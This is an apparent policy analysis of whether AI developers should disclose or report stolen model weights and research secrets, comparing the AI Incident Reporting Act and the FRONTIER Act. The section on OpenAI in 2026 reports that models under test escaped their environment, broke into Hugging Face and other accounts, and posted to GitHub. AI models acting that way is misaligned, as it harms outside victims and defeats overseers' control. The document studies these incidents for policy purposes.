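The evidence on whether fear of publicity makes companies protect themselves better comes from breach notification laws, and it is mixed.

Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment*, tracked the web server software of 213,810 American companies and compared those in California with the rest before and after the state passed its 2002 breach notification law. The law led California companies to use software that was 1.8 to 2.8 percent newer, or about ten days on average by one of his estimates. For companies with the most popular websites, it was about a month newer. He called the effect modest. The study measured only one visible part of security, and companies may have improved other parts more.

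Studies conflict on whether later state laws reduced breaches. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found significantly fewer breaches after states adopted the laws. It also found that companies subject to them were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* found that companies became more likely to invest more in cybersecurity. But *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, and its estimates were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely.

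One difficulty is that researchers count breaches partly from what companies disclose, so a law that makes companies more open can make breaches appear more common even if security improves. Applying these results to AI developers is harder still, because they have few competitors and would suffer most from the theft of secrets that these laws don't cover. Publicity may improve their security, which is a reasonable argument for disclosure, but this effect is unproven.

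### The costs of an announcement

An intruder can learn from an announcement what the company has noticed. One who still has access may then hide better, delete traces or quickly copy whatever is left. This risk mostly disappears once the company has removed the intruder, who will notice the lost access anyway.

News that a stolen model is in circulation may also attract buyers. A thief can sell the same file many times, and an announcement on the company's website would confirm that the file is genuine. Other hackers may conclude that the company is an easy target. Haapamäki and Sihvonen report that industry groups objected to the SEC's annual disclosures on related grounds, warning that detailed descriptions could expose companies' defenses to attackers. A short announcement without technical details avoids most of that danger, but criminals would still learn that the model is in circulation.

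Companies often cite police investigations as a reason to delay disclosure, and sometimes they are right, as when the Justice Department supported F5's delay in 2025. But Amir and colleagues found no law enforcement request in any of the 47 cases in which companies had withheld information about an attack. OpenAI could not have used this reason in 2023, since it had not told the police.

Publicity can also worsen relations between states. After Google's announcement, the U.S. government formally asked China for an explanation. CECC's *Chinese Official Calls Chinese Internet "Open" in Response to Google Issue* (2010), published by a U.S. commission on China, quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman replying that foreign companies had to obey Chinese law and that Google was "no exception". That March, Google (2010) explained that the attacks and China's restrictions on speech had led it to conclude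 that it could no longer censor its results. The dispute was about censorship as well as hacking, so China's reaction can't be attributed to the hacking accusation alone. But a public accusation that China had stolen an American company's best model would probably cause more anger today, and the accusation might be wrong. A company can reduce this risk by announcing the theft without naming a suspect.

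The victim's reputation may suffer too. Block (2025) found in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* that share prices fell on average after companies disclosed material incidents to the SEC, and that smaller companies tended to do worse. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) cites a study of 202 severe American breaches, after which investors generally treated the companies as riskier, so raising money became more expensive. Industrial companies, which deal less directly with consumers, suffered less. In the study by Amir and his coauthors, the fall after a disclosed attack was too small to distinguish from chance.

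Public disclosure can harm a company's reputation, and some of that harm is intended, since investors and customers should think less of a company that protects its secrets badly. But publicity, like a reporting duty, could punish the companies that look hardest for intruders.

### OpenAI in 2023 and 2026

OpenAI did not tell the public about the forum hack in 2023, but it published an account of the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026, while it was still investigating. OpenAI (2026) described the test its models had been taking, how they reached the internet, and the kinds of weaknesses they exploited to break into Hugging Face. It wrote that it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened and what models can now do.

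The most likely explanation for the difference is that Hugging Face had announced the breach five days earlier and was still reconstructing the attack, so OpenAI could not expect its own role to stay secret. In 2023, apart from the hacker, only OpenAI's staff and board knew about the hack. The theory behind the study of listed companies predicts this pattern, because a company loses little by staying silent until outsiders suspect something.

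The two incidents also had different victims. The forum hacker took OpenAI's own secrets, whereas OpenAI's models had attacked another company, which had every reason to demand an explanation. The 2026 account also served OpenAI's interests, because the company could present the episode as evidence of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invite security teams to apply for access to them. Admitting that someone had read its research forum would only have made OpenAI look weak.

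OpenAI may also have become more open in general. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had described a separate incident a day earlier, in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI later set up a public page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, and added to it from July to September. By then, laws in California and the European Union required some incident reports, so regulators were more likely to ask questions. This doesn't show what OpenAI would do if thieves took its weights and nobody else knew.

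The 2026 disclosures also came in stages. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was ongoing. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services during the incident. In August it published its full report, which Constantin (2026) summarized in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. According to that summary, OpenAI had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue.

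Even then, outsiders had to rely on employees speaking to the New York Times for some of the story, as they had after the forum hack. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a September 29 Times report that two employees had warned top executives about poor monitoring during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

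*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, argues that no voluntary system will persuade developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputation, and that governments will probably have to require some disclosure. It adds that insurers have sometimes helped the companies they cover hide damaging information. OpenAI's behavior only partly supports the argument. It volunteered embarrassing facts in 2026, but mostly after another company had made the incident public.

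### Delays and anonymous summaries

Most benefits of telling the public do not depend on speed. Voters can debate a theft three months later, and investors can still judge whether the company kept its promises. The main exception is the benefit to businesses that run the model, but the developer can warn them before it tells the public. A delay would address several objections to publicity, because it would give the company time to remove the intruder and the police time to investigate, and the first public account would be more accurate.

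The SEC rule already lets listed companies delay disclosure if the Justice Department agrees. The delay is initially up to 30 days, and the department can extend it. No similar arrangement exists for private companies such as OpenAI because they have no disclosure duty to postpone.

A company that delays disclosure may never disclose. Amir and his coauthors found that share prices fell by an average of 4.83 percent in the month after discovery for attacks that companies had hidden for at least 14 days, compared with 3.56 percent for all withheld attacks. Companies may hide worse attacks for longer, or investors may react more strongly to longer delays. Software security offers a partial model. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details even if the manufacturer has not finished. A fixed deadline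 works because the company does not choose when the details come out.

Another compromise is to publish information about incidents without naming the companies. California's yearly summaries of critical safety incidents, which start in January 2027, will do this. The Office of Emergency Services must also leave out anything that would put trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security at risk. The summaries could inform debate about how often incidents happen, but they would not help a customer choose between developers or show which company had broken a promise.

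Anonymity is also hard to maintain with so few developers. Suppose a summary mentioned one stolen model and readers could think of six companies that might own it. Investors would put the chance that any given company was the victim at about 17 percent, well below the 40 percent at which managers tend to disclose. But the other five companies could truthfully deny the theft, and readers could then infer that the silent one was the victim. The office could avoid this by reporting thefts together with other incidents, but readers would learn less.

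California's first summaries are unlikely to raise this problem, because a theft that has not yet hurt anyone will normally be missing from them.

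## What would a duty to report stolen weights or secrets have to specify?

Two bills in the House of Representatives would require companies to report a theft of model weights even if the theft has not yet hurt anyone. Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) in June 2026. In July, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a much longer bill that also covers audits and emergency powers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes the FRONTIER Act as the core of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released seven weeks earlier.

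The table compares two bills from the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Neither has become law, but anyone drafting a reporting duty would face the same choices as their sponsors, who often chose differently from each other.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those the Commerce Department designates, by capability or other thresholds | Foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
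| Trigger for weights | Unauthorized access, theft, credible attempts at theft, or evidence that the weights have left | Unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration |
| Deadline | 7 days, or less if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | 72 hours, and 24 hours to tell the police if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in |
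| Use of the report against the company | Mostly forbidden | No limit |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day | $1 million a day |

### Whose models

Both bills, like the state laws, put the duty on the developer, so a cloud provider that lost the weights would not have to report the theft. The developer's deadline would start only once it had good reason to believe the theft had happened. The FRONTIER Act lets members of the public submit confidential reports, so an engineer at the cloud provider could report the theft that way. But the under secretary has to review only the developers' reports, and the bill does not protect an employee whose boss finds out.

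The FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold as the state laws, and many recent Claude models fall below it. The under secretary could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so if developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the act. But the bill is stricter than the state laws on small companies. Whatever its revenue, any developer that has trained or started training a frontier model has to report incidents and can be fined for failing to.

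H.R. 9477 would let the Commerce Department decide which models are covered and give it 180 days to set thresholds. The department would have to give particular weight to whether a model can do the dangerous things the bill lists, such as helping with cyberattacks or weapons development. This could cover a small, efficient model that the FRONTIER Act misses. But a model's capabilities are harder to measure than the computing operations a company uses, and two competent testers may disagree about what a model can do.

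Unfinished models are hard to cover under either approach. A copy stolen halfway through training may still be below a computing threshold like those in the state laws, and the company may not have tested what it can do. The FRONTIER Act counts a foundation model only if somebody has made it available or used it in commerce, so a company could argue that the bill doesn't cover a model nobody has used yet. That argument would be weaker once the company's employees had started using the model, because other parts of the bill explicitly cover internal use.

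### The trigger

Obernolte and Trahan's bill closely follows California's definition of a critical safety incident but leaves out the words about death or injury. A company would have to report the theft itself and wouldn't need to trace what the thieves did next.

Leaving out those words also makes the emergency rule more useful. A company that learns of an imminent deadly attack using its stolen model has 24 hours to tell the police, while California's version does not apply until the theft has hurt someone.

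The trigger has no exception for trivial cases, and the bill does not define "unauthorized access". A company could have to file a federal report within three days because an employee opened a weights file out of curiosity or a backup program had the wrong permissions. The Frontier Model Forum's complaint about broad definitions is fair here, although few people at a well-run company have access to the weights of its best model.

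The FRONTIER Act also does not cover failed attempts. If hackers spent three months inside a company's network and the security team removed them an hour before they reached the weights, the company would not have to report the intrusion, even though other developers need to know how the hackers got in.

Moran's bill, H.R. 9477, covers attempted theft of weights that the company reasonably thinks "had a credible prospect of obtaining" them. The clause is badly written because it does not specify who had the prospect, presumably the thief, or whether the condition limits only attempts or also unauthorized access. If it limits both, the bill does not cover the curious employee, because nobody was likely to leave with the file. If it limits only attempts, the bill has the same problem with trivial cases as the FRONTIER Act.

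The company first judges which attempts were credible, so an optimistic security team could decide that very few were. The word "reasonably" lets the department question that judgment, and the bill lets it inspect records and issue subpoenas, but the department would still need some reason to start looking.

A separate clause of H.R. 9477 covers near misses. A company must report an incident that only luck or a third party prevented, if it was reasonably likely to happen and would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety. For example, foreign police might arrest hackers for something else when the hackers already have working credentials for the weights. If the company's own safeguards stopped the hackers, this clause doesn't apply, but the company might still have to report a credible attempt.

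Under the bill, "evidence" that the weights have left the company also triggers the duty to report. If someone offered the file for sale online and a sample looked genuine, the company would have to report it even if it had found no sign of an intrusion.

### The deadline and the report

The FRONTIER Act allows a company 72 hours to report and H.R. 9477 allows seven days. Both deadlines start when the company reasonably believes the incident happened, so it cannot wait for proof. The two reports also differ in content.

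Under the FRONTIER Act, the company reports the date of the incident, why it qualifies, and whether it involved a model in internal use. The under secretary can require more by regulation, and the company can amend its report later. Under H.R. 9477, the company reports anything it knows about the suspected attacker, the method of attack, the weakness exploited, and the safeguard that failed. It also reports what the theft might mean for national security. Seven days is a short time to gather this information, but the company has to include only what it knows at the time and must send supplements as it learns more.

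Following Arnold and Llerena's advice to start with a short notice, a company could send the FRONTIER Act's notice within 72 hours and the details in Moran's list some weeks later. That first notice should probably still include the method of attack if the company knows it, so that officials can warn other developers.

Neither bill sets a date for a final report. Under H.R. 9477, the company has to keep adding to its account as long as it learns anything material. For a stolen model, that could go on for years, and officials would not clearly know when to close the case.

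A reporting duty might not cover thefts that companies already know about. Both deadlines start when a company learns of an incident or comes to believe one has occurred. A company that learned of a theft in 2025 could argue that its deadline can't have started before the law existed, and so never starts. To learn how often thieves have already succeeded, Congress would have to add a one-time duty to report past thefts. Companies would strongly resist having to admit to incidents they had lawfully kept quiet.

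### Who reads the report

Both bills send the reports to the Commerce Department, but they differ on what it may do with them. H.R. 9477 lets the department share reports with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement agencies, which must follow the same restrictions. Those agencies could compare the intruder's methods with those used in other cases.

The FRONTIER Act has no such provision. It limits access to staff with "a specific need to know", and it is unclear whether that includes an analyst at another agency. Yet any state attorney general who opts in receives the reports. A detailed account of how hackers broke into an AI company could therefore reach dozens of state offices, each with its own computer security, while the agencies best able to identify the hackers have no express right to see it.

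H.R. 9477 requires the department to inform ten leaders of Congress, including the Speaker of the House and the chairs of both intelligence committees, within 48 hours if a report describes an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The department has up to 30 days in some other cases. Members of Congress need to know whether the law works, but they could learn that from a summary. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach, with yearly anonymized reports to Congress and the president starting by January 2028.

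Neither bill requires the department to warn anyone. H.R. 9477 comes closer to the warning power that Arnold and Llerena want, because it lets agencies use a report to prevent a risk to public safety, which would presumably include calling a competitor or a hospital. The FRONTIER Act's access rule could make an official hesitate to make such a call.

The FRONTIER Act and H.R. 9477 also authorize no budget. According to a commentary by LawAI, the earlier discussion draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and put it in charge of much of the new system. The FRONTIER Act instead creates an under secretary. Large developers would pay fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

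### Secrecy and use against the company

H.R. 9477 exempts reports from federal public records requests and from state and local disclosure laws. It also provides that a company does not give up trade secret protection by filing one.

The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for incident reports, but its exemption from public records requests covers only independent assessors' reports, which are in a different section. If a journalist requested a company's incident report, the company would have to rely on the general federal exemption for confidential business information. That exemption would probably protect most of the report, but copies held by state attorneys general would be subject to each state's public records law. The omission may be an oversight, and one more sentence in the bill could close the federal gap.

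The bills differ most on whether anyone can use the report against the company. Under H.R. 9477, nobody can use it as evidence in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the company that filed it, and agencies can't use it to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action. An investor who sued the company for carelessness could still demand the original server logs, because the bill doesn't protect the facts behind the report.

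H.R. 9477 makes an exception for agencies that use the report to respond to a risk to national security or public safety. If a report showed that the thieves got in through a contractor's account that was still open, an official could clearly ask the company to close it. The official could also rely on the exception if another law allowed an agency to order the closure, but the bill itself creates no power to order better security. A company that reported a theft and then did nothing would face no penalty under the bill.

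A report under the FRONTIER Act could have more serious consequences for the company. Large developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must comply with their own published security frameworks, and a theft report could be the first evidence that one of them had not. If the company had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, the under secretary could order an extra outside assessment after the theft.

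The bill also allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension can restrict only the developer's own work with the model, so it would cut off customers while the thieves kept running their copy. Suspension would make more sense if hackers were still inside the company's network, since the secretary could make it depend on specified security measures.

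Companies might nevertheless welcome that part of the bill. It would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing an order, and an initial order would normally lapse after 45 days. By contrast, the government took an Anthropic model offline in 2026 without a formal process. A developer would have less reason to fear reporting a theft if it knew what the government could do next, though officials could still act on other legal grounds.

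### Penalties

Both bills count each day of a continuing violation separately, so a company that failed to report for a year could owe up to $365 million under the FRONTIER Act and $730 million under H.R. 9477. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

A fine matters only if somebody discovers the theft. If managers thought there was a one in 20 chance of discovery within the year, the expected fine would be at most about $18 million under the FRONTIER Act and $37 million under H.R. 9477. That is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it may be enough to persuade managers to file a confidential report, which doesn't frighten investors or advertise the company's weaknesses. It would not be enough if they expected the report to leak or to become evidence against them, so the confidentiality rules probably matter more than the size of the fine.

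The bills also differ on who can impose penalties. Under H.R. 9477, the Commerce Department would impose them after a hearing and would have to consider the company's culpability and any good-faith effort to comply. Under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. attorney general or a state attorney general who has opted in would have to seek them in court.

### Research secrets and source code

Neither bill requires a company to report that a person has stolen its research secrets or source code.

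The FRONTIER Act defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that is in a frontier model, is adjusted during training, and helps determine how the model turns an input into an output. This clearly excludes training code, which isn't a parameter. It also excludes the settings that engineers choose before training, such as how fast the model should learn, because training does not adjust those numbers in the way it adjusts weights. The bill lets the under secretary ask for more information about an incident, but not add new kinds of incident.

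H.R. 9477 defines "model weights" more loosely, to include "other internal artifacts" of a model that are sufficient to reproduce it or enable its operational use. The phrase more naturally covers a compressed or converted copy of the weights, which might no longer contain the original numbers but would still run, than a complete package of training code, data and instructions. A lawyer might argue that such a package is sufficient to reproduce a model, but it is not inside the model and is of little use without a great many chips.

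The bill's clause on theft also uses the term "model artifacts" without defining it. Engineers often use the term for the files that accompany a model, such as its configuration and the table that converts text into numbers, and sometimes for code. The clause applies only when a model autonomously tries to transfer "model weights or related model artifacts". A company might therefore have to report it if an AI agent sent its training code to an outside server, but would have no such duty if a human hacker copied the same code there.

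Moran's bill could still cover research secrets, because it lets the Commerce Department add, by regulation, any other incident or combination of circumstances relating to serious harm to national security or public safety. Officials who thought a stolen training recipe would help a rival state could try to use this power. They would have to link the theft to a covered model and then describe what a company must report, which the bill's sponsor avoided doing.

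Research secrets are harder to define than weights because an idea has no clear boundaries. A thief either has a copy of a weights file or doesn't, but a method for training models more cheaply may be spread over 40 forum posts, half of them wrong, and rivals may already know part of it from published papers. How much the theft matters depends on what the thief already knew, which the victim usually can't find out.

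Trade secret law uses a broad definition and lets a judge or jury decide, often years later, whether particular information qualified. A company with three days to report a theft cannot wait for that decision. The EU's NIS2 rules, which make the theft of trade secrets a significant incident for cloud providers, nevertheless use the concept. An American law could simply copy that wording, but it would also cover stolen price lists and customer contracts, and officials interested in AI would have to sort through those reports.

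A theft of secrets is also hard to date. An intruder may read a company's internal forum for months, and each new post could be a new theft. An employee who leaves for a competitor learned the recipe lawfully and does something wrong only on revealing it there. The old employer may begin to suspect this a year later, when the competitor releases a surprisingly good model. It is not obvious when the company first had a reasonable belief that a theft had occurred.

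Detecting stolen ideas is even harder. A company can watch for terabytes of weights leaving its network, but ten pages of text take up about 30 kilobytes and would not stand out by size. A duty to report stolen ideas would therefore fall mainly on companies that keep detailed records of who reads what.

A law could avoid these problems by tying the duty to a system instead of a secret. It could require a report whenever an outsider gets into a system where the company's staff routinely discuss or store unpublished research on its most capable models. Nobody would have to decide what the research was worth, and the relevant date would be the day the company discovered the intrusion. The Defense Department's clause for contractors works in roughly this way, requiring a report when an incident affects a system that holds protected information. Limiting the duty to outsiders, including former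 employees who still have a working password, would exclude a current employee who opens the wrong folder.

Such a rule would miss anyone who memorized a recipe and left with it. It could also lead companies to move sensitive discussions to systems that arguably fell outside it, which might be less secure.

The law could also require a report whenever a company tells its board of directors about an intrusion into its research systems. By then the company has already decided that the event matters, and the board's minutes record the date. But managers who want to avoid a report might stop telling the board, which would then lose the chance to press them for better security.

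### The 2023 intrusion under the bills

OpenAI would not have had to report the 2023 forum hack under the FRONTIER Act. According to the sources, the hacker copied design discussions but never reached the systems that held the models, so nobody accessed any weights. The hack also did not involve a model escaping, deceiving its developer or hurting anyone.

The bill might not have required a report that spring even if the hacker had taken the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about a fifth of 10^26 operations, so OpenAI would not have been a frontier developer unless it had already started training a much larger model.

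H.R. 9477 comes closer to covering the hack but would probably not have applied either. Commerce could have designated GPT-4 as a covered model because of its abilities, but OpenAI would have had to report the hack only if it reasonably thought that the hacker was trying to steal weights and might succeed. Staff sometimes paste passwords into internal messages, which may give an intruder a way into more important systems. If OpenAI had found such a password in the posts the hacker copied, along with signs that the hacker was after the weights, it might have had to report the hack as an attempt. No public information suggests this.

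The near-miss clause would not have covered the hack, because OpenAI could have said that its safeguards worked by keeping its models on separate systems. A system-based trigger would have covered it if an internal forum counted as a research system. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the intrusion in April 2023, so the company could hardly have denied knowing about it.

### Other proposals in Congress

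The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, planned to introduce on July 23, is mainly about shutting models down. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to stop or slow a dangerous model, and companies would have to build the technical means to do so. They would also have to report incidents, and fines could reach $20 million a day. The bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally to models developed with at least $100 million of computing power.

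Politico's list of possible grounds for a shutdown includes a model that hides its abilities or evades shutdown, a loss of control, and conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage, but not theft by a person. A kill switch also wouldn't stop a stolen copy, because the company can turn off only the machines it controls. GPT-4 would probably have fallen below this bill's cost threshold, since its training reportedly cost $78 million.

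In September, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford proposed a transparency bill (Ashley Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The Federal Trade Commission would enforce its disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The commission has long experience with companies that mislead the public but is not equipped to hunt for foreign hackers, so it would be an odd choice to receive confidential reports of stolen weights.

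Senate leaders have meanwhile discussed a broader law. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that the negotiators included John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. They were considering a "duty of care", under which the Secretary of Commerce could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products.

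A duty of care is a poor substitute for a reporting duty. The secretary would have to ask about a company's precautions, and the company could describe them accurately without mentioning that a thief had got past them. A duty of care might also make companies more secretive, because a theft would be evidence that their precautions had not been reasonable. If Congress adopted a duty of care, protections like those in H.R. 9477 would become more important.

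### Overriding the states

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of law the clause targets. The bill forbids states to enforce such laws as well as to adopt them, which weakens any argument that a law already in force is not "new". General breach notification laws would survive, because they don't single out AI developers.

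In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies objected to this kind of trade. They asked Congress to set a strong minimum that states could exceed, and not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The objection has little force for stolen weights, where the FRONTIER Act requires more than any state does.

The argument that the override blocks state reporting rules is stronger for research secrets than for weights. The override covers the reporting of events in a model's development or training that "bear on the potential" for catastrophic harm, and a developer could argue that the theft of a training recipe is such an event. If a court agreed, states could not require companies to report the theft, and the federal law would not require it either. Congress could avoid this by limiting the override to the kinds of incident that the act itself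 makes reportable.

Most large companies would like a single national rule. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that technology companies and consumer advocates both wanted certainty from a different transparency bill, but the companies preferred a softer approach and the advocates wanted stricter measures. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat and that bill's lead cosponsor, said he had consulted model developers to "minimize objections". California's injury condition came out of a similar effort, so the trigger in the FRONTIER Act may change in negotiations.

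### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records that H.R. 9477 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25, with Moran as its only sponsor. The FRONTIER Act, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, went to that committee and to the Science Committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

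One of those sponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Such rules would address models that escape and would not change how the bill treats theft.

On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. By September 29, the Senate talks were at a standstill, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). President Trump had said on September 14 that existing powers were adequate, which Rozen took as a sign that he would not sign new rules for AI.

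The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.
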